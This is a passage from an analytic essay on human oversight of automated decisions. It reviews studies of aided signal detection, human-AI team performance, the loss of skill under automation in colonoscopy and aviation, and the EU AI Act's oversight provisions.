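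The explanation's content probably matters more than the formula. In the mazes, a wrong answer always came with a path through a wall, so the explanation itself was enough to refute it. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose such perfect explanations deliberately and acknowledge that real systems do not provide them. A written argument for a tutoring decision can sound convincing even if the decision is wrong, and a reader needs to know about tutoring to see why. Other cues can increase agreement without offering evidence. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with chatbots, found that participants agreed more often with a warm chatbot when it was wrong. Some accepted its answers unchecked even though they had fact-checking tools.

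*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reports another interaction, in which people without expertise rely more heavily on AI advice, especially as tasks become more complex. If that extra reliance means more missed errors, complexity harms beginners more than experts. The weakest-link rule predicts the opposite. If a system's score falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the combined score falls from 0.8 to 0.5 for an expert at 0.8 but stays at 0.4 for a beginner at 0.4. Multiplying the scores also predicts a larger loss for the expert. If beginners do lose more, this suggests that skill at least partly compensates for complexity. However, greater reliance is not always a mistake, since a beginner facing a hard task may be right to defer to a good machine.

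Accountability is even harder to reduce to a single score. Hondrich and Ruschemeier cite work by Mosier and colleagues in which people who had to account for themselves either verified more or concentrated on making a good impression. Their response may have depended on whether they felt responsible for how they decided or for the outcome. For example, a caseworker who has to explain how they checked a file has a reason to check it, while one judged only on the result might prefer to agree with the software, because an error the software also made is easier to excuse.

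Kupfer and colleagues suggest that this distinction may explain why their text about responsibility had no effect. They cite earlier studies in which performance improved when people were responsible for the process, but not when they were responsible for the outcome. Their own text mixed the two, since it made participants responsible for the decision and also told them to expect questions about their reasoning. Other findings do not fit a simple rule that accountability for the process helps and accountability for the outcome does not. The accountability that helped in Skitka and colleagues' flight simulation was for overall performance or accuracy, which are closer to outcomes, and the meta-analysis that Hondrich and Ruschemeier cite favoured accountability for the outcome on difficult tasks.

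A defender of the formulas could give accountability a high score when that kind of accountability suits the task, for example scoring accountability for the process at 0.8 on easy files and 0.4 on hard ones. The context score would then depend on how difficult the system is to check, so an assessor could no longer find the weakest factor by scoring the three factors separately.

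## How well human-machine pairs perform against their members

In more than a hundred experiments, researchers have measured how often a person, a machine and the two together are right on the same kind of case. On average, the pair was right more often than its worse member but less often than its better one. Testing whether a pair is only as good as its worse member is easier than finding out what limits the check inside it, because researchers can compare these results without scoring the system, the user or the context.

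### A person behind an automated monitor

Much of this research uses signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two states apart from how readily they report one of them. Sensitivity (d′) measures the first. It is zero for someone who guesses, and it rises when a person detects more real signals without raising more false alarms. For someone who doesn't favour either answer, a d′ of 2 corresponds to 84% accuracy, and a d′ of 3 to 93%.

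A detection rate alone can be misleading when two parties judge the same case. Suppose a person flags 82% of real problems and 14% of harmless cases, while a machine flags 93% and 7%. If their errors are independent and the pair flags any case that either member flags, it catches 1 − 0.18 × 0.07 = 98.7% of the problems. But it also flags 1 − 0.86 × 0.93 = 20% of the harmless cases, more than either would alone. Sensitivity takes both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate into account.

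Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied this theory to factories, flight decks and power plant control rooms. In their model, an automated monitor watches the process and alerts a person, who then decides whether something is wrong. The person therefore knows the machine's judgment before making their own.

In the same year, Robinson and Sorkin worked out how the person should use that verdict. In their contingent criterion model, the person requires more evidence to contradict the machine than to agree with it, by an amount that depends on the machine's reliability. If the machine's verdicts are right 93% of the time, the odds in their favour are 93 to 7, or about 13 to 1. The person should overrule the machine only when their own evidence favours the other answer by more than 13 to 1.

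### Seven models of how people use an aid

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, tested how close people come to this ideal. In three experiments, 113 people judged whether blue or orange dots held a slight majority in an image. They judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that was right 93% of the time. They knew the aid's accuracy and learned after every image whether their own answer had been right.

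Participants were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid, averaged over the two kinds of image. They would have reached 93% by copying the aid's answers.

Bartlett and McCarley then calculated how well each participant would have done under seven models of joint decision-making. The table lists the models from best to worst. The last column gives the model's predicted sensitivity minus the sensitivity participants achieved, so a positive number means participants did worse than the model.

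| Model | How the pair decides | Predicted minus observed d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Combines both parties' evidence, with more weight on the more sensitive party | +1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | Combines both parties' evidence with equal weights | +0.92 |
| Optimal contingent criterion | The person overrules the aid only when the contrary evidence is strong enough | +0.69 |
| No/no | Answers "orange" if either party does | +0.46 |
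| Best decides | The more sensitive party decides every case | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | The person settles disagreements at random, following the aid 93% of the time | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | The person settles disagreements at random, following the aid half the time | −0.27 |

Under optimal weighting, the pair's sensitivity (d′) is the square root of the sum of the members' squared sensitivities. A person with a d′ of 2 and an aid with a d′ of 3 would together reach √(4 + 9) ≈ 3.6, or about 96% accuracy. The participants performed far below this level, with results between those of the two least efficient models, in which people settle disagreements without considering how strong the evidence is.

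When Bartlett and McCarley looked at how the aid's verdict changed people's answers, none of the seven models fitted well, so people were not necessarily settling disagreements at random. Two looser models fitted about equally well. In one, each person defers to the aid at their own fixed rate. The other is the contingent criterion model with people shifting too little towards the aid. They prefer the second because the first works only if rates of deference are spread evenly from never to always. In the second model, participants shifted about half as far towards the aid as they should have. By a rough calculation, they overruled it when their own evidence was about 3 to 1 against it, as if it were right only three times in four.

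Participants also seem to have ignored useful information. In two of the three experiments, the aid displayed a number showing how strong its evidence was. Participants could have followed the aid when the number was high and relied on their own eyes when it was low. But the aid raised sensitivity about as much with the number (by 0.48 and 0.58) as without it (by 0.55). Bartlett and McCarley suggest that people were avoiding the effort of reading and remembering the number.

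### Better aids and other tasks

A follow-up, *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2021), compared aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. Only the 85% and 96% aids improved performance. Efficiency, meaning performance relative to the best possible use of the aid, was close to ideal with the 60% aid and became poor as aid accuracy increased.

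Under the optimal weighting formula, someone who is right 84% of the time alone could gain less than one percentage point from perfect use of the 60%-accurate aid, about 8 points from the 85% aid and about 14 from the 96% aid. Underusing an aid therefore loses more accuracy when the aid is better. The pairs with better aids still performed better, but they left more of the possible gain unused.

The dot images are artificial, and people might do better on a task they find meaningful. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley (2022) asked people to look for knives in X-ray images of luggage, again with a 93% reliable aid. People used the aid even less efficiently than in the dot task. The three experiments varied when the aid's verdict appeared, how common the knives were and how certain people could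 be about what they were looking for. Performance was similar in all three and came closest to the coin flip, the worst model they considered.

In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024) reanalysed five experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same face. People aided by a facial recognition system consistently did worse than the system alone, and their results were again closest to the least efficient models. Carragher and Hancock had collected these data for an earlier paper, so the pattern doesn't depend on a single laboratory's experiments. But McCarley is a co-author of all four papers, and all the tasks only require people to look at an image and choose between two answers. A caseworker who can look up records or call a claimant has more ways to discover that a machine is wrong.

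### When the pair beats both

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) cover a much wider range of tasks in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They collected 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. From these they drew 370 comparisons, which they expressed as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

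| The pair compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The better member | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The AI alone | +0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| The worse member | +1.14 | 0.90 to 1.38 |

The average pair was therefore far better than its worse member and slightly worse than its better one. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies were more likely to be published if AI helped people, so the 0.64 may be too high. The comparison with the better member is biased slightly against the pair, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to be high partly by luck.

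Pairs beat both members when the human alone was better than the AI alone (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI alone was better (g = −0.54). The AI was better in 249 of the 370 comparisons, which helps explain why the average across them is negative.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with experiments by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy for several tasks. In one, the task was to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the pair 69%. In another, the task was to classify images of birds. The AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and the pair 90%.

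Vaccaro and colleagues plausibly suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, but a simpler explanation may account for part of the pattern. The human made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they studied. A person who is better than the AI can match the better member just by keeping their own answers, and any sensible use of the AI then makes the pair better than either member alone. A person who is worse than the AI has to give up many of their own answers just to match it. If people generally give an aid too little weight, as they did with the dots, pairs will tend to succeed when the person is better and fail when the AI is better, even if everyone is equally good at judging when to trust it.

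A pair can also beat both members when the AI is better, if someone divides the work well. In an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, a model estimated how confident a person would be about each image, kept the images on which its own confidence was higher and passed the rest to the person. Alone, the model was right 75% of the time and people 67%. Together they were right 84% of the time. Only three of the 106 experiments set the division of labour in advance, too few to show that it generally helps.

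Pairs may be improving relative to their better members. The average effect against the better member was −0.56 for studies published in 2020 and −0.47 for 2021, but 0.01 for 2022 and 0.11 for the first half of 2023. Neither of the last two differs significantly from zero, so the more recent pairs roughly matched their better members. The tasks also differed from year to year, so this is weak evidence of progress. The clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed in 2026 had similarly mixed results.

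### Predicting a pair without a combination rule

Bartlett and McCarley's models all assume a particular way that people combine the machine's judgement with their own. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky avoid this assumption in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (MIT working paper, 2025, revised August 2026). They measure how often people are right after seeing a given AI output, and use these measurements to predict how the same people would do under other arrangements.

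Agarwal and colleagues asked 1,501 people to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each person judged 30 statements and could search the web. They also saw GPT-4o's probability that each statement was true, which the researchers had adjusted so that, for example, 70% of the statements marked 0.7 were true.

People judged whether statements were true when shown x, the AI's probability that each statement was true. The AI answers "true" when x is above 0.5 and "false" when it is below, so its own accuracy is the larger of x and 1 − x. At x = 0.5 the AI was guessing, while people were right 62% of the time. People were more accurate than the AI when x was between 0.33 and 0.69. Outside that range, where the AI was more confident, they would have done better by copying it.

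To predict how an arrangement will perform, a designer averages A(x) over the statements that people judge and the AI's accuracy over those it decides alone. Suppose half the statements have an x of 0.57, where A is 0.64, and half have an x of 0.81, where A is 0.79. If people judge everything, the prediction is 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.79 = 71.5%. If the AI decides the second half alone, the prediction rises to 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 72.5%.

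With this method, the designer needs to know the curve A(x) but not how laziness, overconfidence and distrust affect it. The method relies on the strong assumption that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the AI presents it or which statements it covers. Agarwal and colleagues call the curve a sufficient statistic because, under this assumption, choosing the best arrangement requires no other information about people's behaviour.

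They tested the predictions on new participants, each of whom worked under five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Person without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Person sees the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Person sees one of three rounded probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases; person decides the rest without AI | 74.8% | 74.7% |
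| AI decides confident cases; person decides the rest with the AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

GPT-4o alone was right 73.3% of the time, so the accuracy of the ordinary pair in the second line again fell between that of its two members. The two arrangements that divided the cases between people and the AI were more accurate than either alone. When the AI handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its probabilities for the rest added almost nothing to accuracy.

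The largest error, 1.6 points, is for people without AI. The method treats them as if they saw a probability of 0.65 for every statement, since they knew that about 65% of the statements were true. They did better than predicted, probably because the statements on which the AI was confident were also easier for people. This kind of overlap makes the parallel formula unreliable. It is mild here, but the predictions could be much worse where it is stronger.

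Agarwal and colleagues also examined why people didn't follow the AI more often. They estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their underuse of the AI's information would add only 0.1. In the first stage, 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true. People put in less effort when they saw the AI's probabilities, a form of interference, but this had little effect on the quality of their own information.

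Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, was 86.4% accurate with web search. They predict that accuracy would be 83.0% if people saw the model's probabilities and decided every case, and 86.7% with the best division of cases. These predictions assume that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's, which nobody has tested.

### What the results mean for each rule

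The table applies the rules for combining factors to the two members of a pair and compares the predictions with four observed results. The product is the prediction for a pair arranged in series, and the last line is the prediction for a pair in parallel, assuming independent errors in both cases.

| | Dots | Hotel reviews | Birds | Fact-checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 84% | 55% | 81% | 68.9% |
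| Machine alone | 93% | 73% | 73% | 73.3% |
| **Pair, observed** | **90%** | **69%** | **90%** | **72.3%** |
| Product | 78% | 40% | 59% | 50.5% |
| Minimum | 84% | 55% | 73% | 68.9% |
| Average | 88.5% | 64% | 77% | 71.1% |
| Maximum | 93% | 73% | 81% | 73.3% |
| Parallel | 99% | 88% | 95% | 91.7% |

The minimum and the product underestimate the pair's performance in all four columns, and the parallel rule overestimates it. A better machine raised the pair above the person's own level for the dots, the hotel reviews and the fact-checking, which could not happen if the weakest-link rule were true of whole pairs.

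These three results don't show full compensation either, because that would have brought the pair at least up to the machine's level. A weighted average describes them fairly well. The pair's accuracy was between 65% and 78% of the way from the person's to the machine's, so a weight of about 0.7 on the machine would predict all three results to within about two points. However, no weighted average can produce the result for birds, because an average never exceeds its largest component.

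The bird and hotel review examples suggest that no formula based only on the members' scores will reliably predict how well a pair performs. Performance also depends on whether the members are right on different cases and whether someone can tell which of them is right. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, in which two systems based on GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 audited patient records and stated their confidence in each verdict. The systems were almost equally accurate but differed in their need for human review.

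None of this refutes Hondrich and Ruschemeier's claim, which is about the factors inside the check. A pair can correct many of the machine's errors without checking anything. In the coin flip model, a person who is right 84% of the time never examines the aid's verdict and chooses between it and their own answer by coin flip. When a 93% accurate aid is wrong, the person has the right answer in 84% of cases and keeps it half the time, which gives a detection rate of 42%. The coin flips also replace 8% of the aid's correct outputs with wrong answers, and the pair is right 88.5% of the time.

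## How improving the machine changes the human check

Improving a machine can change the person who checks it. Explanations can make people too trusting immediately, but a loss of skill takes longer to appear.

Suppose a benefits office scores 0.5 for its software, 0.8 for its caseworkers' skill and 0.7 for time. New software raises the first score to 0.9 and takes over most of the checking. Over the next two years the caseworkers get out of practice, and their skill score falls to 0.4.

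| Rule | Before the purchase | Just after it | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.667 |
| Product | 0.280 | 0.504 | 0.252 |
| Minimum | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.400 |

Under the minimum rule, the limiting factor is first the software, then time, and finally skill. A month after the purchase, the office would find an improvement under all three rules. After two years, it is no better off than before the purchase under the average rule and worse off under the other two. To predict the fall from 0.8 to 0.4, the office would need to know how skill depends on the machine.

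### A model of skill that needs practice

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, offer such an account. In their model, an organisation has to find a particular kind of error, such as a fault in a change to its software. It has some basic evidence that needs no special training, the skill of its staff, and an automated checker that sometimes stops working. Each contributes to squared sensitivity (d′²), and the contributions add up:

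d′² = baseline + skill + checker

This is the optimal weighting formula from the experiments with coloured dots, so it assumes that people make full use of the checker. The participants in those experiments did not. If staff wrongly flag 5% of sound work, the detection rate is Φ(d′ − 1.645), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

Skill fades without practice. In the numerical illustration, 15% of it disappears in each period, and the organisation adds back as much as it is willing to pay for:

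next period's skill = 0.85 × current skill + new skill

People gain new skill through training or through routine practice, which means doing work by hand that the machine could do faster. The organisation weighs the training and slower work against the harm from missed errors. It bears all of that harm and foresees that skill will decay, so its choices don't result from complacency or from passing losses on to others. A working checker has a 3% chance of being unavailable in the next period, and an unavailable one has an 88% chance of staying unavailable. Overall, a checker is unavailable a fifth of the time.

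A better checker makes skill less valuable because extra evidence matters less when there is already plenty. With a baseline of 0.25, the formula gives the following detection rates when skill rises from 2 to 3.

| Checker's contribution to d′² | Skill of 2 | Skill of 3 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (not working) | 44.2% | 56.3% | 12.0 |
| 2.25 (weak) | 68.3% | 75.8% | 7.5 |
| 16 (strong) | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.1 |

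While the checker works, the organisation expects a 97% chance that it will work in the next period. With the weak checker, the extra unit of skill adds an average of 0.97 × 7.5 + 0.03 × 12.0 = 7.6 points to the next period's detection rate. With the strong checker, it adds about 0.5 points, although the skill costs the same. The full model also counts later periods, when a failure is more likely, but skill is still worth much less with the strong checker.

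### Detection before and after a failure

Gan and Gan solve the model for three checkers. The table gives the results after a long spell without failures followed by a long interruption.

| Checker | Routine practice kept | Skill | Detection while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (2.25) | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium (6.25) | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
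| Strong (16) | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

People with no training in the task would detect 12.6% of errors, so when the strong checker fails, the staff behind it are only slightly better than beginners. If they had kept the skill of the staff behind the weak checker, they would detect 75.0%. But while the strong checker worked, that skill would raise detection only from 99.3% to about 99.9%, which the organisation doesn't consider worth the cost.

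The organisation still does better overall with the strong checker, missing an average of 8.8% of errors across working and interrupted periods, compared with 15.0% with the weak one. During interruptions, however, it misses 41.3% with the strong checker and 23.0% with the weak one. The overall averages assume that errors are equally common whether or not the checker is working. If a system change both disables the checker and introduces errors, or a fraudster waits for an interruption, the strong checker's advantage shrinks and may disappear.

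Gan and Gan chose the parameters for illustration, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size. The 21.5% is the worst case in their simulation. Averaged over all simulated interruptions, the staff behind the strong checker detect 28.2% of errors in the first period.

Keeping a reserve of skill need not be expensive. If the organisation with the strong checker starts from the same level of skill but must always have enough to detect half of the errors without the checker, its costs rise by about 15%, but they remain a third below those of the organisation with the medium checker. It can also accept more false alarms during an interruption. If staff flag 20% of sound work instead of 5%, detection when the strong checker first fails rises from 21.5% to 50.6% without any extra skill.

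### When a better checker makes skill more valuable

The result depends on diminishing returns to evidence. If staff may flag only 1% of sound work, returns can increase over some range, because weak evidence rarely passes such a strict threshold. Raising d′² from 1 to 2 then increases detection by 8.9 percentage points, and raising it from 2 to 3 adds 9.5. A slightly better checker could therefore make skill more valuable. This can happen only if the false-alarm rate is below about 2.3% and the checker is still weak. Once the checker and the baseline evidence together detect at least half of the errors, further improving the checker lowers the value of skill at any false-alarm rate.

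The result also requires people to contribute while the checker is working. If their skill matters only when they replace the checker during interruptions, improving how well it performs the rest of the time doesn't by itself make that skill less valuable.

A third possibility is that the evidence from the person and the checker isn't additive. Some tools produce output that only an expert can interpret, so they help experts more than beginners. An organisation can look for this by testing the same people with and without the checker. If the checker adds more to d′² for skilled staff than for others, skill and the checker are complements, and improving the checker may give the organisation a reason to invest in skill.

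### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The closest evidence on whether unaided detection falls comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to help doctors find polyps (growths in the bowel). They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. They measured the share of these colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one cancer or adenoma (a polyp that can become cancerous).

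The share of colonoscopies done without AI that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 before AI was introduced to 22.4% of 648 afterward, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the introduction, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on, so doctors could not reserve difficult patients for it. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the share with adenomas, but also included more men, which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower.

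The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the AI. Sánchez points out that changes over time, differences between patients or the season could also explain the decline. Even if the AI caused it, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspected overreliance. Overreliance seems more likely than lost skill, because the doctors averaged 27.6 years of experience and still performed nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI.

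If using AI does lower doctors' unaided performance, trials in which the same doctors work with and without it may exaggerate its benefit, partly because the doctors have become worse without it. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 points. A 6-point decline in the comparison groups would be large relative to that gain, but it is unknown whether those groups declined at all.

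A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the decline. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after they used a different AI system, and measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Mori also co-authored the Polish study.

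| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before the AI was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about 5 points, so the trial doesn't rule out a decline nearly as large as the Polish one. The AI had not measurably helped these doctors, so they may not have relied on it much. The inexperienced doctors were still learning throughout the study, so ordinary progress could have hidden a loss.

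The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* also describes work by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring signal. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better on their own, but the study included only six doctors. Together, these results cast doubt on a general loss of skill after a few months of using AI, but they cover too few doctors and too little time to settle what happens over years.

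### Practice rules for pilots and reactor operators

Aviation has a longer record, which Gan and Gan summarise. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration responded to an increase in manual handling errors by encouraging airlines to include manual flying in normal operations and training. A study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots found that recent practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flying experience did. In a simulator study, pilots who relied on automation had kept their skill at controlling the aircraft better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires. Losing cognitive skills is more worrying for a human check, because checking a machine's output is mostly cognitive work.

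Encouraging pilots to practice flying manually does not ensure that they do. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the Federal Aviation Administration was not in a good position to determine how often pilots flew manually.

Some rules set a minimum amount of practice. US airline pilots may serve only if they have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within the past 90 days. To keep an active licence, a reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before returning. Reactor operators also take an annual operating test and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator if necessary.

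The test and the simulated events address lost skill more directly than the shift requirement does. An operator can complete seven quiet shifts without diagnosing a fault, just as a caseworker can approve hundreds of files without finding an error. Requiring caseworkers at the benefits office to review a minimum number of files would therefore do little to maintain their skill unless they checked some of those files without the software.

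Gan and Gan also calculate how large a reserve of skill staff need if training takes time. Suppose a check requires a skill level of 1, staff lose 10% of their skill per period, and new training takes effect four periods after the checker fails. Staff who start at exactly 1 fall to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73 before the training takes effect. To stay at or above 1, they must start at 1/0.9³ ≈ 1.37 or higher. They can start lower if checking by hand during the interruption restores their skill, or if earlier trainees are about to finish.

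### Freed time in the O-ring model

Economists have also described how a better machine can improve human work. In Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, making a good requires several tasks, and the good's value depends on the qualities of those tasks multiplied together. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) models a firm's output in the same way, multiplying its workers' outputs, so each worker's improvement is worth more when the others are better.

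The economist David Autor, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), argues that when automation makes some steps more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds the assumption that a worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a radiologist who no longer does routine triage and can spend more time on difficult diagnoses.

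Giving a task to a machine can improve the overall result even if the machine does that task worse than a person, because the person has more time for the other tasks. Suppose a caseworker has 60 minutes for three tasks. The quality of each task is the minutes spent on it divided by 40, up to a maximum of 1, and the overall quality is the product of the three. If the caseworker spends 20 minutes on each task, each has a quality of 0.5 and the overall quality is 0.125. If a machine takes over one task and does it at a quality of 0.3, the caseworker can spend 30 minutes on each of the other two. Their quality rises to 0.75, and the overall quality rises to 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.169.

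The improvement depends on the caseworker keeping the time the machine saves. If the office allows only 40 minutes per file after buying the machine, the two human tasks each stay at 0.5 and the product falls to 0.075. Even people who keep the time may not use it. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people put in less effort when they saw the AI's probabilities.

### Why skill falls in one model and quality rises in the other

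| Assumption | Gan and Gan | Gans and Goldfarb |
|---|---|---|
| What the machine does | Gives evidence on the question the person is judging | Takes over a separate task |
| How the contributions combine | They add up as evidence | Their qualities multiply |
| What human quality depends on | Past practice and training | Time spent on the task now |
| Where the saved time goes | Into faster or cheaper production | Into the remaining human tasks |

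How the contributions of staff and machine combine affects whether an organisation has a reason to maintain its staff's skill. When their evidence adds up with diminishing returns, a strong machine makes up for weak staff, so paying for skill looks wasteful. When their qualities multiply, a better machine makes good staff more valuable. The same can happen when the result is only as good as the weaker of the two, because a better machine can leave the staff's skill as the limiting factor.

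Both models can apply to the same check. Software that retrieves a claimant's records resembles the O-ring model, because it takes over one step and leaves the caseworker more time to judge the records. Software that marks a claim as suspicious is closer to Gan and Gan's checker, because it answers the question the caseworker is supposed to answer. An office that buys both in one package may improve its caseworkers' judgement on some files and make it seem unnecessary on others.

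Caseworkers can immediately use the time that automation frees, whereas their skill fades over months or years. In the 60-minute example, automating the task raises the quality of each remaining task from 0.5 to 0.75. If the caseworkers later get a third less done per minute because they lack practice, that quality returns to 0.5. This could happen if the automated task had taught them skills they needed for the others. *Workflows and Automation* models such links between tasks and finds that workers may keep doing some tasks that a machine could do because these improve their other work.

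To find out which effect is stronger, Gan and Gan propose giving a checking tool to teams in random order and repeatedly testing their members without it. They would also give extra training to some teams, chosen at random, to see whether it replaces the lost practice. The tests would have to be large. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the standard error for d′² is about 0.8 for staff like those behind the medium checker, while the loss from one period without practice or training is only 0.37. An organisation that gave its reviewers one test of this size before the rollout and another a period later would probably miss the decline.

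## Minimum conditions for human oversight in law and design

A legislator writes one rule for thousands of organisations without testing any of them, whereas an organisation can test its own reviewers and adjust their working conditions. The right form for the legislator's rule depends on how the factors of verification combine.

### What each formula would require of a law

Suppose a legislator wants every office to reach a verifiability of 0.6. If verifiability is the minimum of the scores for the system, the user and the context, the law only needs to require at least 0.6 for each factor. If it is the average, the law can require a total of at least 1.8 and let each office find the cheapest way to reach it. An office with a better interface could then train its staff less. Even the office described earlier, which had no time to check anything, would pass under this rule if it were taken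 literally.

The product is harder to regulate with separate floors. For the product to reach 0.6, each of the three factors must be at least 0.6, because the other two can't exceed 1. But an office that scores 0.6 on all three has a product of only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. To guarantee a product of 0.6, the legislator would have to set each floor at about 0.84, which would fail an office at (1, 1, 0.7) even though its product is 0.7. Separate floors therefore either pass some offices whose product is below 0.6 or fail some whose product is above it.

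Legislators may still prefer to set a minimum for each factor, because an inspector can check a training certificate more easily than a detection rate. A law that sets such minimums is therefore not evidence that the weakest-link rule is true.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many used in education, asylum cases and public services. It divides responsibility for meeting them between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it.

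Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. In the version the European Parliament approved in 2024, Article 14(4) lists five things the overseer must be able to do: understand and monitor the system, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it, and stop the system. Article 26(2) requires deployers to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support".

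| Factor | Provider's duties under Article 14 | Deployer's duties under Article 26(2) |
|---|---|---|
| System | Design for effective oversight, interpretable output, ways to override and stop | None |
| User | Help in understanding the system and staying aware of automation bias | Competence and training |
| Context | None | Authority and support |

Context has the least coverage. Neither Article 14(4) nor Article 26(2) mentions minutes per case, workload, distractions or performance targets. The benefits office with two minutes per file could buy an interpretable system, train its caseworkers and authorise them to override it without giving them any more time. A court could object that two minutes is not "necessary support", or that such oversight is not effective, but the office would have to guess how much time the court would consider enough.

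The Act also sets no fixed level for its minimum requirements. The five abilities apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider may need to do little about some of them.

In the 2024 text that DATUREX reproduces, Article 14(5) forbids deployers to act on certain biometric identifications until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed them. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum can be exempt. Where the rule applies, a wrong identification takes effect only if both reviewers confirm it, so they form a parallel arrangement for catching errors. But either reviewer can block a correct identification, so a second reviewer also adds false overrides.

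These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page shows the amended text as of 27 July 2026. The amendment moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026).

### The duty to enable awareness

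The paragraph on automation bias is unusual. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU provision that names a cognitive bias, and the legislative history doesn't explain why the Act names only this one. (Ruschemeier also co-wrote the paper that proposed the weakest-link claim.)

Laux and Ruschemeier mainly object that the Act puts the duty on the wrong party, or at least on too few parties, because it explicitly requires only the provider to enable awareness of the bias. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training and the working environment, and the bias occurs among the deployer's staff. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could read Articles 14 and 26 together and extend the duty to deployers, as far as deployers control the causes.

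Laux and Ruschemeier worry that providers will treat the AI Act's duty to make overseers aware of automation bias as a requirement to print a notice. Vicente and Matute's experiments on warnings suggest that such a notice would achieve little. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 demands effective oversight, providers should have to take measures that reduce the bias. Some measures, such as a lower workload, can reduce it without making anyone more aware of it.

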